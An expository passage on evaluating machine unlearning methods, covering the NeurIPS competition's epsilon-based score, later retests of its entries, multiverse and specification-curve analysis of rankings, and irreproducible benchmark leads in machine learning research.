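The competition defined success by whether an observer can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. Suppose one group of models learned from all the data and then went through unlearning, while another group never saw the forget set. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so each group contains many slightly different models. A method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

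Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two kinds of model swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the groups are identical. With δ fixed at a small value, a lower ε means better unlearning.

Nobody can check every possible set of models, so the organisers estimated ε from how often an observer goes wrong. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) gives the procedure. For each photograph in the forget set, it takes the outputs of 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models and looks for the rule that best separates them, such as "unlearned if the model's confidence is above this threshold". The rule has two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that it mistakes for retrained ones, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that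 it mistakes for unlearned ones. Then

ε = max{ln((1 - δ - FPR) / FNR), ln((1 - δ - FNR) / FPR)}.

If the best rule has an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30, and δ is zero, the two logarithms are ln(0.90 / 0.30), or 1.10, and ln(0.70 / 0.10), or 1.95. ε is the larger, 1.95. In the second ratio, the rule labels 70% of retrained models "retrained" but only 10% of unlearned ones, so a retrained model is seven times as likely to get that label.

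Each photograph then gets points based on its ε. An ε below 0.5 gives 1 point, and each further step of 0.5 halves the points, so an ε of 1.95 gives 0.125. The table shows the result when both error rates are equal.

| Both error rates | ε | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.0625 |

The forgetting score is the average over all photographs. The final score multiplies it by two ratios of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, one on the retain set and one on test data. For example, a forgetting score of 0.10 with ratios of 0.98 and 0.95 gives a final score of 0.093.

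Even for the leading entries, an observer could usually tell unlearned models from retrained ones. The fifth-placed entry's final score was 0.079, where perfect unlearning would score about 1. If every photograph had scored roughly the same, an observer would have misjudged only about one model in ten.

The ranking also depends on the choice of points system. Suppose method A has an ε of 1.75 on every photograph, which earns it an average of 0.125 points. Method B has an ε of 0.25 on 15% of photographs and 4.25 on the rest, which earns it an average of 0.153 points. B wins, although an observer could easily detect unlearning on 85% of the photographs. The organisers considered scoring each method by its worst photograph instead, but feared that this would be too pessimistic and would not separate the methods, many of which perform similarly in the worst case.

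### Sampling the models in different ways

In their 2024 analysis, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the organisers estimated the forgetting score in several ways that differ mainly in how much compute they need. For most of these estimates, they used 1,024 models of each kind at a time and repeated the calculation 20 times.

| Sampling | Original models | Retrained models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
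| Fresh models every time | 20,480 | 20,480 | The standard for comparison |
| Random draws from a pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | Close to the standard |
| The same models every time | 1,024 | 1,024 | Same order |
| One original model | 1 | 1,024 | Underrated Fanchuan |

The competition had used the version that needed the least compute, with one original model and 512 retrained ones. This shortcut also biased the score against the eventual winner, Fanchuan. Fanchuan adds no random noise, so its unlearned models, all started from a single model, were probably too alike to match the variety of the retrained ones. The variance formula for training seeds implies that rerunning a method on one model cannot make up for this.

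The organisers checked the ranking in two more ways. They had chosen and tested the observer's rule on the same models, which exaggerates how well it works. When they tested it on new models, the forgetting scores rose but the ranking stayed the same. It also stayed the same when they changed the number of models used for testing.

These checks covered the forgetting score, which ranked the methods differently from the leaderboard. Sebastian, fourth in the competition, had the highest forgetting score, but its score also fell the most when accuracy was taken into account, which is unsurprising for a method that resets 99% of the weights. Shibata, Murakami and Yamauchi (2025), in *An experimental study to compare the performance of machine unlearning methods*, point out that Sebastian also had the best final score when the organisers used 1,024 models. They attribute its rise from fourth to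 first to the number of models, but the organisers had also chosen new people to forget and sampled the original models differently.

### The entry that nobody could rerun

The organisers analysed seven of the top eight entries, leaving out the fifth because they could not reproduce it. This may have made the ranking look more stable than it was, since an entry that is hard to reproduce is also likely to change score.

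The fifth-placed entry was unusual because it used one method to produce some of its 512 models and a different method to produce the rest. The first method transposed the grids of weights in the convolutional layers and retrained the model, while the second trained the model on invented labels for the forget set. In *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* (2024), toshi_k, one of the two entrants, writes that the first method produced 246 models and the second 266. Alone, the methods scored 0.072 and 0.071 on the public leaderboard. The mixture scored 0.079 on the final leaderboard, but the two leaderboards used different forget sets, so the gain may not be due to mixing.

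The competition's definition allows mixing because it compares groups of models, and mixing may help because retrained models vary too. But a company answering a deletion request would deploy one model, made by one method or the other. The team also submitted the reverse mixture, with 266 models from the first method and 246 from the second, which scored 0.076. Changing the source of 20 models in 512 should make little difference, so much of the gap between the two mixtures' scores is probably noise.

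### An advantage for the entrants

Several competition entries also outscored established methods, but their designers had spent weeks trying to raise this particular score. *Machine Unlearning*, a slide deck by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, includes the fourth-placed entrant's account of tuning on public leaderboard scores. The winners used larger batches to fit eight training passes into the time limit instead of six.

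The established methods may have been designed with other measures in mind. The organisers made the comparison fairer by tuning them on the final score, but they chose among at most 27 versions of each method, while entrants could design new methods for the test. The entries' lead is therefore good evidence that they do well on this score, but weaker evidence that they are better unlearning methods in general.

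### The accuracy gap

Most researchers lack the compute to train hundreds of models to score one method, so they often use the accuracy gap instead, which is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. In the organisers' analysis, the retrained models classified 85.6% of forget-set photographs correctly. Models unlearned with the competition's baseline, simple fine-tuning on the retain set, classified 93.6% correctly, so the gap was 8 points.

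Fine-tuning did badly on both measures, but overall the accuracy gap was a poor predictor of the forgetting score. Several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores.

An average can hide large differences on individual photographs. Suppose retrained models classify each of two photographs correctly half the time, while unlearned models are right 95% of the time on the first and 5% on the second. Average accuracy is 50% for both groups, so the accuracy gap is zero. But an observer who guesses that a model was unlearned whenever it classifies the first photograph correctly would be wrong about 5% of unlearned models and 50% of retrained ones. Those error rates give an ε of ln(0.50 / 0.05), or 2.3, which earns 0.0625 points. The second photograph earns the same score if the observer guesses "unlearned" whenever the model gets it wrong.

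The organisers also tried a simple membership inference attack. It seemed to rank the entries differently from the forgetting score, but the confidence intervals were too wide for a firm conclusion.

### The same score on other data

The order did change on a second dataset. The organisers used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters, and cut it to the size of the face dataset to give the old settings a good chance of working. They ran each method first with those settings and then with light tuning, trying three values for each of three settings. Sebastian was by far the best without tuning. The organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan, the competition winner, in the range they tried. With light tuning, the established method Random Labels overtook some of the leading entries.

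The organisers caution that more tuning could change this order again. Their experiment measures how easily someone can reuse a method on new data, which matters to a developer, but not how well the method could do after extensive tuning.

Shibata and colleagues retested the top five entries using the competition's score. For the fifth, they tested only the half that transposes weights. They also varied the size of the forget set and added CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. These are the final scores.

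| Entry | Faces, 2% forgotten | Faces, 0.5% | CIFAR-10, 2% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | 0.081 | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Kookmin | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Seif | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Sebastian | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Transposed weights | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The first column is closest to the competition, and its ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.4 with the official ranking. Forgetting fewer faces moves Sebastian from first to last, and tau between the two face columns is -0.2. Tau is -0.4 between faces and CIFAR-10 with 2% forgotten.

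Shibata and colleagues give no confidence intervals and tuned only the fine-tuning stage of each method, so small differences in the table mean little. But noise probably doesn't explain Fanchuan's collapse on CIFAR-10, where Kookmin scored about 40 times as high. In the example Shibata and colleagues plot, Fanchuan's models all had nearly the same confidence in their answer, while the retrained models varied. This resembles the weakness the organisers had noticed when they started from a single model.

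### Seven entries among 18 methods

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) ran a larger retest, *Deep Unlearn*, with different data and different measures. They compared 18 methods, including the top seven entries, on nine of the ten possible pairings of five image datasets with two types of model. They ran each method from ten training seeds and gave it 300 tuning trials per pairing, far more than the organisers had used. The forget set was a random 10% of the training images.

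They ranked the methods on two measures. The first adds up the relative gaps in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the retain, forget and test sets. The second is how badly a simple membership inference attack does. For each measure, they sorted the methods into three groups by score and counted how often each method landed in the best group, with a maximum of nine.

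| Competition place | Entry | Best group, accuracy | Best group, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fanchuan | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | Kookmin | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | Seif | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | Sebastian | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | Transposed weights | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | Amnesiacs | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | Sun | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline | Fine-tuning | 8 | 6 |

Kookmin held up best, and the transposed-weights method was close behind. Both also resisted a stronger attack on CIFAR-10. Fanchuan ranked below six methods on accuracy and nine on the attack. Among the seven entries, Kendall's tau with the competition order is 0.29 for accuracy and -0.14 for the attack, with ties counted as neither agreement nor disagreement.

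Fine-tuning went from the lowest forgetting score in the organisers' analysis to joint first on accuracy. More tuning may have helped, but toshi_k found that training the baseline for more than one epoch lowered its competition score. The choice of measure probably matters too. Cadet and colleagues' first measure includes a relative version of the accuracy gap, which the organisers had found a poor guide to their own score. Their second relies on a type of attack, and *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) identifies pitfalls in existing metrics based on that type of attack.

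Rankings also reversed in ways the overall counts don't show. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Fanchuan scored best on the accuracy measure among the 15 methods that produced usable models, with a total deviation of 0.04. Kookmin scored second worst, at 0.71, because its test accuracy was only 38%, compared with 55% for the retrained reference. On UTKFace, another dataset of faces with age labels, Fanchuan came 12th of 17.

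Cadet and colleagues' third ranking counts how often no other method beats a given method on both measures at once. Seif leads with four such cases. Kookmin has none, despite being joint first on each measure separately. It was usually near the top, but some other method always did slightly better on both. A developer who wants a dependable default might still prefer Kookmin, and one who can test several methods on the data at hand might start with Seif.

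### Two kinds of stability

The organisers' stable ranking is compatible with the reversals elsewhere because they come from different kinds of change. In the sampling experiments, the organisers kept the dataset, the forget set and the definition of success fixed, and estimated the same quantity in several ways. Better sampling brings each estimate closer to that quantity, so the ranking should settle unless methods are nearly tied or a shortcut is biased against one of them.

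A new metric or dataset changes what is being measured and can change the ranking, as when GradDiff moved from last to first in *OpenUnlearning*. Showing that a ranking holds with more seeds or models therefore does not show whether it would hold under another reasonable metric.

For deletion, arguably the only definition of success that matters is matching the retrained reference, so a different ranking under a cruder measure, such as the accuracy gap, is no reason to doubt the competition's ranking. This argument handles disagreements between metrics well, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between datasets. The competition applied its definition to one fixed dataset and forget set, and its organisers warned at the outset that they could not guarantee that the results would carry over to other settings.

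The CIFAR-10 results support that warning, because the winner came last even though the methods were scored the same way. A paper could fairly cite the competition as evidence that Fanchuan was among the best methods for forgetting people in this face dataset. Kookmin has a stronger record than Fanchuan for use on a new image dataset, although its CIFAR-100 result is a reason to test it on the new dataset first.

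## Multiverse analysis

Evaluators can test for themselves whether a ranking depends on their choices by doing a multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible version of a comparison and report all the results. Each complete set of choices, together with the ranking it yields, is called a universe. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed the method for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, and it needs only small changes to work for rankings.

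### Building a multiverse step by step

Steegen et al. reanalysed two surveys by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had reported that fertility shifts women's religious and political attitudes in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships.

1. List the decisions. There were five: which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates.

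2. List the defensible options for each decision. Steegen et al. took these from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators where they could, so that the original researchers would probably accept them. Those papers supplied five definitions of the fertile days.

3. Drop the combinations that make no sense. In the second survey the options multiply to 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 270. In 60 of these, the analysis would use one measure of cycle length to exclude women and a different one to predict their next period. That leaves 210 universes. The first survey did not ask women when they expected their next period, which leaves two ways to estimate that date instead of three, and 120 of its 180 combinations remain.

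4. Run the same analysis in every universe.

5. Show the whole distribution. For religiosity in the first survey, the published p-value was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 universes gave a significant result. With no real effect, the expected number is 6. In the second survey, 88 of 210 universes (42%) were significant for religiosity, and about half were for social attitudes, voting and donations.

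6. Find the decision that drives the result. Steegen et al. printed a grid with one p-value per universe. For social attitudes, most of the variation came from women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". When the analysis counted them as single, the effect was significant in nearly all of the 70 universes. When it counted them as being in a relationship, the effect was significant in none.

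The last step can help researchers find what to fix. A clearer question about relationships would have removed that decision and cut the number of universes from 210 to 70. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse. Better theory can also deflate it by giving researchers a reason to prefer one option.

Multiverse analysis has no set threshold for calling a result robust. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values across universes as a first summary if all the options seem plausible. For a ranking of unlearning methods, the natural equivalent is the share of universes in which each method ranks first. This share is the method's chance of ranking first if the evaluator picks a universe at random, so it means little when some universes are much more sensible than others.

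### A significance test for the whole set

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a closely related method. They sort the estimates from all reasonable analyses from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve, with marks underneath showing which analytic options produced each estimate. They then test all the estimates jointly.

One example from Simonsohn and colleagues is a paper that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Four published critiques had each proposed a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 analyses. The effect had the predicted direction in 1,704 of them but was statistically significant in only 37.

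These counts are hard to interpret because every analysis uses the same hurricanes, so if one gives a positive estimate, most of the others will too. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes at random 500 times, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset. At least 37 analyses were significant in 425 of the shuffled datasets, giving a p-value of 0.85. The evidence for an effect was much stronger in an experiment with fictitious job applications, where applicants with distinctively Black names got significantly fewer replies in 85 of 90 analyses, with a p-value below 0.002.

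A similar test would work for two unlearning methods. If the methods are equally good, their labels should be interchangeable, so the evaluator can swap them for any training seed and recount how many universes each method wins. Five seeds give 2^5, or 32, possible labelings. Swapping every label reverses the real count, so at least two labelings are always as lopsided as the real one, and the two-sided p-value cannot go below 2/32, or about 0.06. A sixth seed would lower this limit to about 0.03, but adding universes would not change it because they reuse the same trained models.

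### Two multiverses in machine learning

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, brought multiverse analysis to machine learning. Many choices in machine learning, such as the learning rate, are continuous, so nobody can run every option. Bell and colleagues run a sample of settings and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They then run the settings that should reduce the total uncertainty most, whereas ordinary tuning concentrates on settings that look good and gives little information about the rest.

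Bell and colleagues' first case study concerns optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. An earlier paper had found that Adam, a popular optimiser, did worse than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, an older one. Two replications then removed SGD's advantage by also tuning epsilon, a small constant in Adam that most people don't change. Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier with both optimisers at 96 combinations of learning rate and epsilon. SGD did better across a wide middle range of learning rates, while Adam did better at low rates and probably at the very highest, where the estimates were less certain. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the performance gap between the optimisers, and epsilon explained almost none.

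In the second case study, Bell and colleagues tested whether models generalise worse when each training step uses a larger batch of examples, as many papers had reported. They varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192, along with the learning rate, the dataset and the type of model. On two of the three datasets, large batches did no harm as long as the learning rate rose with them. The evidence is thinner than the 224 runs suggest, because nine runs failed to converge and the analysis excluded another 115 that never fitted their training data closely enough. On the third dataset, no model that passed this filter got more than 1% of new images right. The formal test also gave only weak evidence that batch size and learning rate interact, since the results were only 1.7 times as likely if they do as if they don't.

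Bell and colleagues expect the objection that the range of options is itself a choice. They answer that setting a range is more principled than picking a single point, and that declaring it lets critics see what to add. This seems right, but their first case study shows how a range can mislead. In each universe, both optimisers use the same learning rate, whereas a practitioner would tune each one separately. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimiser may matter little once the learning rate is suitable. An unlearning multiverse should therefore tune every method within each universe instead of treating bad settings as separate universes.

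### Three models in any order

The closest example in AI safety ranks language models instead of unlearning methods. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test social bias, ToxiGen tests recognition of implicit hate speech, and XSTest tests whether a model refuses harmless requests.

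Li and colleagues varied the prompt template (four options), the decoding (greedy or one of two sampling temperatures), the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five), and the scoring method. A program either extracted an answer from the model's written text or compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. Probability scoring doesn't depend on sampling, so they ran it only with greedy decoding. Each model therefore has 36 universes with written answers and 12 with probabilities on every benchmark except CrowS-Pairs, which allows only the 12. Three models and five benchmarks give 612 scores in total.

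For each pair of models, the minority share is the fraction of universes in which the usual loser won. It is 0 if one model never loses and at most 0.5. The table gives the largest minority share for any pair and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared. The core grid leaves out a step-by-step reasoning prompt and the higher sampling temperature, the two options with the weakest precedent in published benchmarks.

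| Benchmark | Universes | Largest minority share | Orders seen | Share, core grid | Orders, core grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.479 | 5 | 0.407 | 4 |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.438 | 4 | 0.407 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.354 | 5 | 0.444 | 4 |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.292 | 6 | 0.333 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.250 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

On TruthfulQA, one pair of models swapped order in 23 of the 48 universes, so the benchmark gives little evidence about which of the two is more truthful. The average Kendall's tau between two universes was 0.05 on TruthfulQA, 0.63 on CrowS-Pairs, and at most 0.16 on the other benchmarks. On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain all six possible orders of the three models from the full grid, and five of them from the core grid.

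The minority share counts a lead of one question in 295 the same as a lead of 50. Three equally good models would also produce all six orders by chance over 48 universes, so the number of orders alone is not enough to tell near-ties from real reversals. On XSTest, at least, the models' average scores over all the universes differed, with Mistral at 85%, Qwen at 80% and Yi at 76%. Li and colleagues also reran four TruthfulQA universes on three random subsets of the questions and got the same orders apart from one tie, but each subset contained 80% of the questions, so the subsets overlapped heavily.

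Faulty code can create universes that nobody would defend. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' software cut off the end of long prompts, including the question the model was supposed to answer. When they fixed this and seven other faults, some scores changed by up to 51 points.

The study covers only three models of similar size, all compressed to 4-bit precision, and one set of questions per benchmark. Li and colleagues chose the grid by hand and say that it does not represent what evaluators typically do, so a minority share of 0.479 is not the probability that a published comparison is wrong. The study also ranks finished models, not techniques for changing them. Rankings of unlearning methods could be more stable, because the methods can differ greatly in how much they make a model forget, or less stable, because each method also needs tuning.

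### A multiverse for unlearning

Unlearning papers already contain parts of a multiverse analysis. Dorna and colleagues ranked methods by two formulas, *MAAT* used three, and Fan and colleagues compared two answer formats and three judges. None of these papers crosses its options with those of the others. The following illustrative design, which nobody has run, does so for eight methods on TOFU.

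| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Any selection of memorisation, privacy and utility, combined by arithmetic mean, harmonic mean or minimum | 15 |
| Prompts | Original questions, reworded questions, questions that link two facts, forget and retain questions joined together | 4 |
| Decoding | One greedy answer, or the most revealing of several sampled answers | 2 |
| Utility floor | None, 75% or 80% of the original model's utility | 3 |

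The seven possible selections from three scores, combined with three formulas, give 15 distinct rules rather than 21. All three formulas give the same result for a single score, so the three single-score selections add only one rule each. The four larger selections add three each. The whole grid has 15 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 360 universes.

Each floor option has a precedent. The *OpenUnlearning* ranking sets no floor, the 2025 competition used 75%, and Dorna and colleagues used 80% when they tested metrics. The four measures that Dorna and colleagues combine into a memorisation score all come from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed text, so sampling would not change them. For the decoding options to affect the score, the evaluator would have to add a measure of the text the model generates. Privacy attacks don't depend on decoding either, so the universes that count only privacy come in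 identical pairs, which leaves slightly fewer than 360 distinct universes.

The evaluator trains the models once and scores the same checkpoints in every universe. Eight methods, 27 settings per method and five training seeds require 1,080 unlearning runs. Assuming 15 minutes per run, the total is 270 GPU-hours. Repeating the runs for every universe would take 97,200 GPU-hours. Bell and colleagues used 1,138 hours of computing for their own project and paid about $0.68 an hour. At that price, the 270 hours would cost roughly $180.

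Scoring also takes compute. Adding rules and floors requires only arithmetic on existing scores, but four prompt sets and two decoding modes require eight rounds of questions for each checkpoint, or 8,640 rounds in all. At one minute each, they would add 144 GPU-hours, and sampling many answers per question could take far longer. Adding a second base model or a second forget set would require a lot of compute because either would double the number of unlearning runs.

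Within each universe, the evaluator picks the best of the 27 settings for each method by that universe's own rule. This would avoid the problem in *OpenUnlearning*, where selecting by a score that omitted privacy led to an aggressive version of GradDiff that then did badly on privacy. However, a developer who has no retrained reference could not select settings this way. Selecting by memorisation and utility could be a second option, which would double the grid to 720 universes without extra unlearning runs.

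Evaluators with less computing power can vary only the decisions they expect to matter most. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend such a "mini-multiverse" for computational social science, though they warn that choosing these decisions adds flexibility. Fixing the grid in advance limits that flexibility. Linde, Sun and colleagues also want researchers to report the combinations in which the software fails. In unlearning, a run that crashes or leaves a model producing only gibberish should stay in the table as a failure, since dropping it would favour unstable methods.

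### Forty-five universes from published scores

The 15 rules and three floors make 45 of the universes in this grid. Dorna and colleagues' published scores are enough to find the winner of each, so this part needs no new experiments. The analysis extends the earlier recalculation, which used only the harmonic mean for its seven selections of scores. The table counts first places across the 45 universes.

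| Utility floor | SimNPO | GradDiff | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

SimNPO ranks first in 62% of the universes, and four of the eight methods never rank first. GradDiff ranks first in ten, but one of these is uncertain. When methods are scored by the arithmetic mean of memorisation and privacy with no floor, GradDiff and RMU are too close to separate using rounded scores, so RMU may have ranked first instead.

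The choice of which scores to include changes the winner most often. Among pairs of universes that differ only in that choice, the winner changes in 54%, compared with 36% of pairs that differ only in the floor and 17% of pairs that differ only in the formula. Deciding whether privacy belongs in the total is therefore more urgent here than choosing between harmonic and arithmetic means.

These 45 universes share one training seed, one set of prompts and one tuned version of each method, so they do not measure how noise or retuning would change the counts. Some also use rules that few people would defend, such as ranking by utility alone.

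### Options that answer different questions

The main objection to multiverse analysis comes from Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), who argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that the method works only if the options are interchangeable. If one option is better than another, or measures something else, a large grid can hide a sound result among unsound ones. Suppose an analysis has five decisions with two options each, and only one option per decision is justified. Then only 1 of the 32 universes (3%) is sound. With three options per decision, it is 1 of 243 (0.4%).

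Del Giudice and Gangestad use simulated data on 300 people to show how a mechanical multiverse can hide a real effect. In the simulation, inflammation raises depression by 0.20 on a standardised scale. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, which made 1,216 analyses. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the analyses were significant, so a reader would probably conclude that the effect was not real. One cause was that many analyses controlled for fatigue, which distorts the link between inflammation and depression because both cause fatigue in the simulation. When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only justified options, they had two multiverses of six analyses each, one for each plausible account of the role of fatigue.

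They distinguish three ways in which options can fail to be equivalent, and all three occur in unlearning.

- One option may measure the same thing less well. In Chen and colleagues' tests, multiple-choice accuracy was barely better than guessing at telling which models had learned the facts.
- Two options may concern different effects, as a rule for deletion and a rule for capability removal do.
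- One option may be less precise. On TOFU, a forget set of two authors gives a much weaker test than one of 20.

A pooled grid is misleading mainly because deletion and capability removal need different rules. For deletion, a sensible rule has to count privacy and utility, and should rank the retrained reference above every method. Five of the 15 rules do this. For capability removal, the evaluator can leave out privacy and count memorisation and utility, as three of the rules do. The other seven ignore either utility or forgetting, or take the minimum of all three scores, which ranks SimNPO above the reference. Here are the winners again, with three floors for each rule.

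| Goal | Universes | First places |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 15 | SimNPO 15 |
| Capability removal | 9 | GradDiff 6, AltPO 3 |

Most of the disagreement disappears. With no floor, GradDiff beats SimNPO under 5 of the 15 rules, for a minority share of 0.33. Among the deletion rules GradDiff never beats SimNPO, and among the capability rules it always does, so the share is zero for each goal. What remains under capability removal comes entirely from the floor, since GradDiff wins with a floor of 0.75 or none and AltPO wins at 0.80. The objection is correct for this comparison: pooling the goals makes the ranking look much more fragile than it is for someone who knows which goal they have. (SimNPO's perfect record still includes its near-tie with RMU.)

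Analyzing unlike options separately does not always make model rankings stable. In *SafetyRepro*, written answers and answer probabilities arguably measure different things. On TruthfulQA, the three models ranked in the same order in all 12 universes that used probabilities, so much of the instability there came from written answers and from mixing the two. But on XSTest, written answers alone produced all six possible rankings.

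Defenders of multiverse analysis can accept separate grids and keep the rest of the method. Steegen et al. exclude options that are clearly inferior, and Simonsohn et al. admit only analyses that fit the theory and are statistically valid. Both concede that this takes judgement, but they consider reporting a single analysis worse, because it relies on the same judgements without showing how much they matter.

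Combining universes for different unlearning goals in one grid is also legitimate when the published claim covers unlearning in general. If a paper claims that its method is the best at unlearning without naming a goal, disagreement between the results for deletion and capability removal counts against that claim. Universes built for capability removal are irrelevant when the paper claims only that its method is the best at deletion.

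An author could call an option "not equivalent" because it doesn't rank their preferred method first. Del Giudice and Gangestad say authors must justify each classification with evidence or theory, and should publish the reasons along with the results. For unlearning, some reasons are easy to check, such as whether a rule ranks the retrained reference above every method, but others are not. For example, nobody has shown whether questions that link two facts measure leftover knowledge better than direct questions do, or test something different. Del Giudice and Gangestad would treat such a choice as uncertain and have the evaluator report a separate ranking for each type of question, without averaging them.

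## Benchmark leads that could not be reproduced

Sorting universes by goal made SimNPO's first place for deletion look solid, but every universe in that count used the same published experiments. If someone ran the experiments again, the lead might not appear. An irreproducible lead is a published advantage over rival methods that other researchers don't find when they repeat the comparison with reasonable care. It can fail in three ways:

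- Other researchers run the same method and cannot get the published score.
- They get the score, but the lead disappears once the rivals are tuned equally well.
- The score belongs to a variant that the developer picked from many or never released, so it doesn't describe what other people can use.

None of these failures proves selective reporting, since noise, faulty code or a badly run competing method can also produce a false benchmark lead. Most re-tests show only that authors could have reported results selectively, but a few show that this happened.

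### Scores that did not come back

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had this problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a standard algorithm called TRPO ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). This shows that results from five seeds can mislead, but it was only one of 126 possible splits, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

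Results also depended on the choice of code. Three implementations of TRPO, using networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the same task. An author could report a large improvement over TRPO just by comparing a new method with the weakest of the three.

These experiments show that researchers had the opportunity to select which results to report. As evidence that some did, Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only the top few of several runs. They presumably learned this from the papers themselves. If so, the authors had disclosed it and it was not selective reporting in the sense used here, although it would still inflate the scores.

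*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested language models trained to solve mathematics problems and found similar trouble. It ran nine models with 20 seeds each, and scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. The noisiest test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Moving one model to different hardware changed its score on that test by up to 8 points.

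Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated recent models using one standard set-up. Several developers had started from the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and reported gains from further reinforcement learning. Most of these gains shrank to little or nothing, and few were statistically significant. Models trained on worked solutions held up much better, so the re-test did not simply lower every score.

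Too few runs cannot fully explain the failed reproductions. Results for one model, OpenRS, did not hold up even though its developers had averaged 32 attempts per question. Differences in software, hardware and sampling settings may have contributed. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no evidence that developers hid worse runs.

### Leads over badly tuned rivals

The best-known re-test of this kind concerns recommender systems. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers that proposed neural recommenders at leading conferences. They looked for working code and data, wrote to the authors when either was missing, and waited 30 days for a reply. They obtained both for only 7 papers. The other 11 results may have been correct, but outsiders could not easily check them.

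They ran each of the seven neural methods with its authors' settings and compared it with simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked. They tried 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to at least one simple method. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found the same for 11 of 12 reproducible methods.

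On one dataset, a neural recommendation method called CMN put the right item in its top five for 42% of users. Recommending the most popular items to everyone did so for 54%, but the original paper had not included that baseline. Omitting a strong baseline is enough to create a lead, whether or not the authors had tested it and hidden the result.

Another method, SpectralCF, beat every simple rival by a huge margin on its authors' published training and test data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that popular items were far more common in that test set than they would be in a random split. When they made new random splits following the original paper's procedure, SpectralCF scored slightly below the popularity list. SpectralCF's authors did not explain the discrepancy when asked. The lead clearly depended on the published split, but it is unknown whether anyone chose that split to produce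 the lead or made it by mistake.

In two cases, the authors' published code used test scores to select results. The code for MCRec checked the test score after every epoch and kept the best result for each metric separately, so no single version of the model may have achieved both the reported precision and the reported recall. The code for NeuMF used test results to choose the number of epochs. This is stronger evidence of selection than a failed rerun, because it shows what the authors did with results they had seen. It doesn't show intent to mislead, and authors who wanted to hide the practice would be unlikely to publish the code.

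The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20%. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then tuned SLIM, an older linear method, on the same Netflix data. Mult-VAE kept its lead on only one measure, the share of relevant items found in the top 20 (26.3% against 25.5%). On a measure that gives more weight to relevant items near the top of the list, SLIM was slightly ahead for lists of 20, and the two were almost level for lists of 100.

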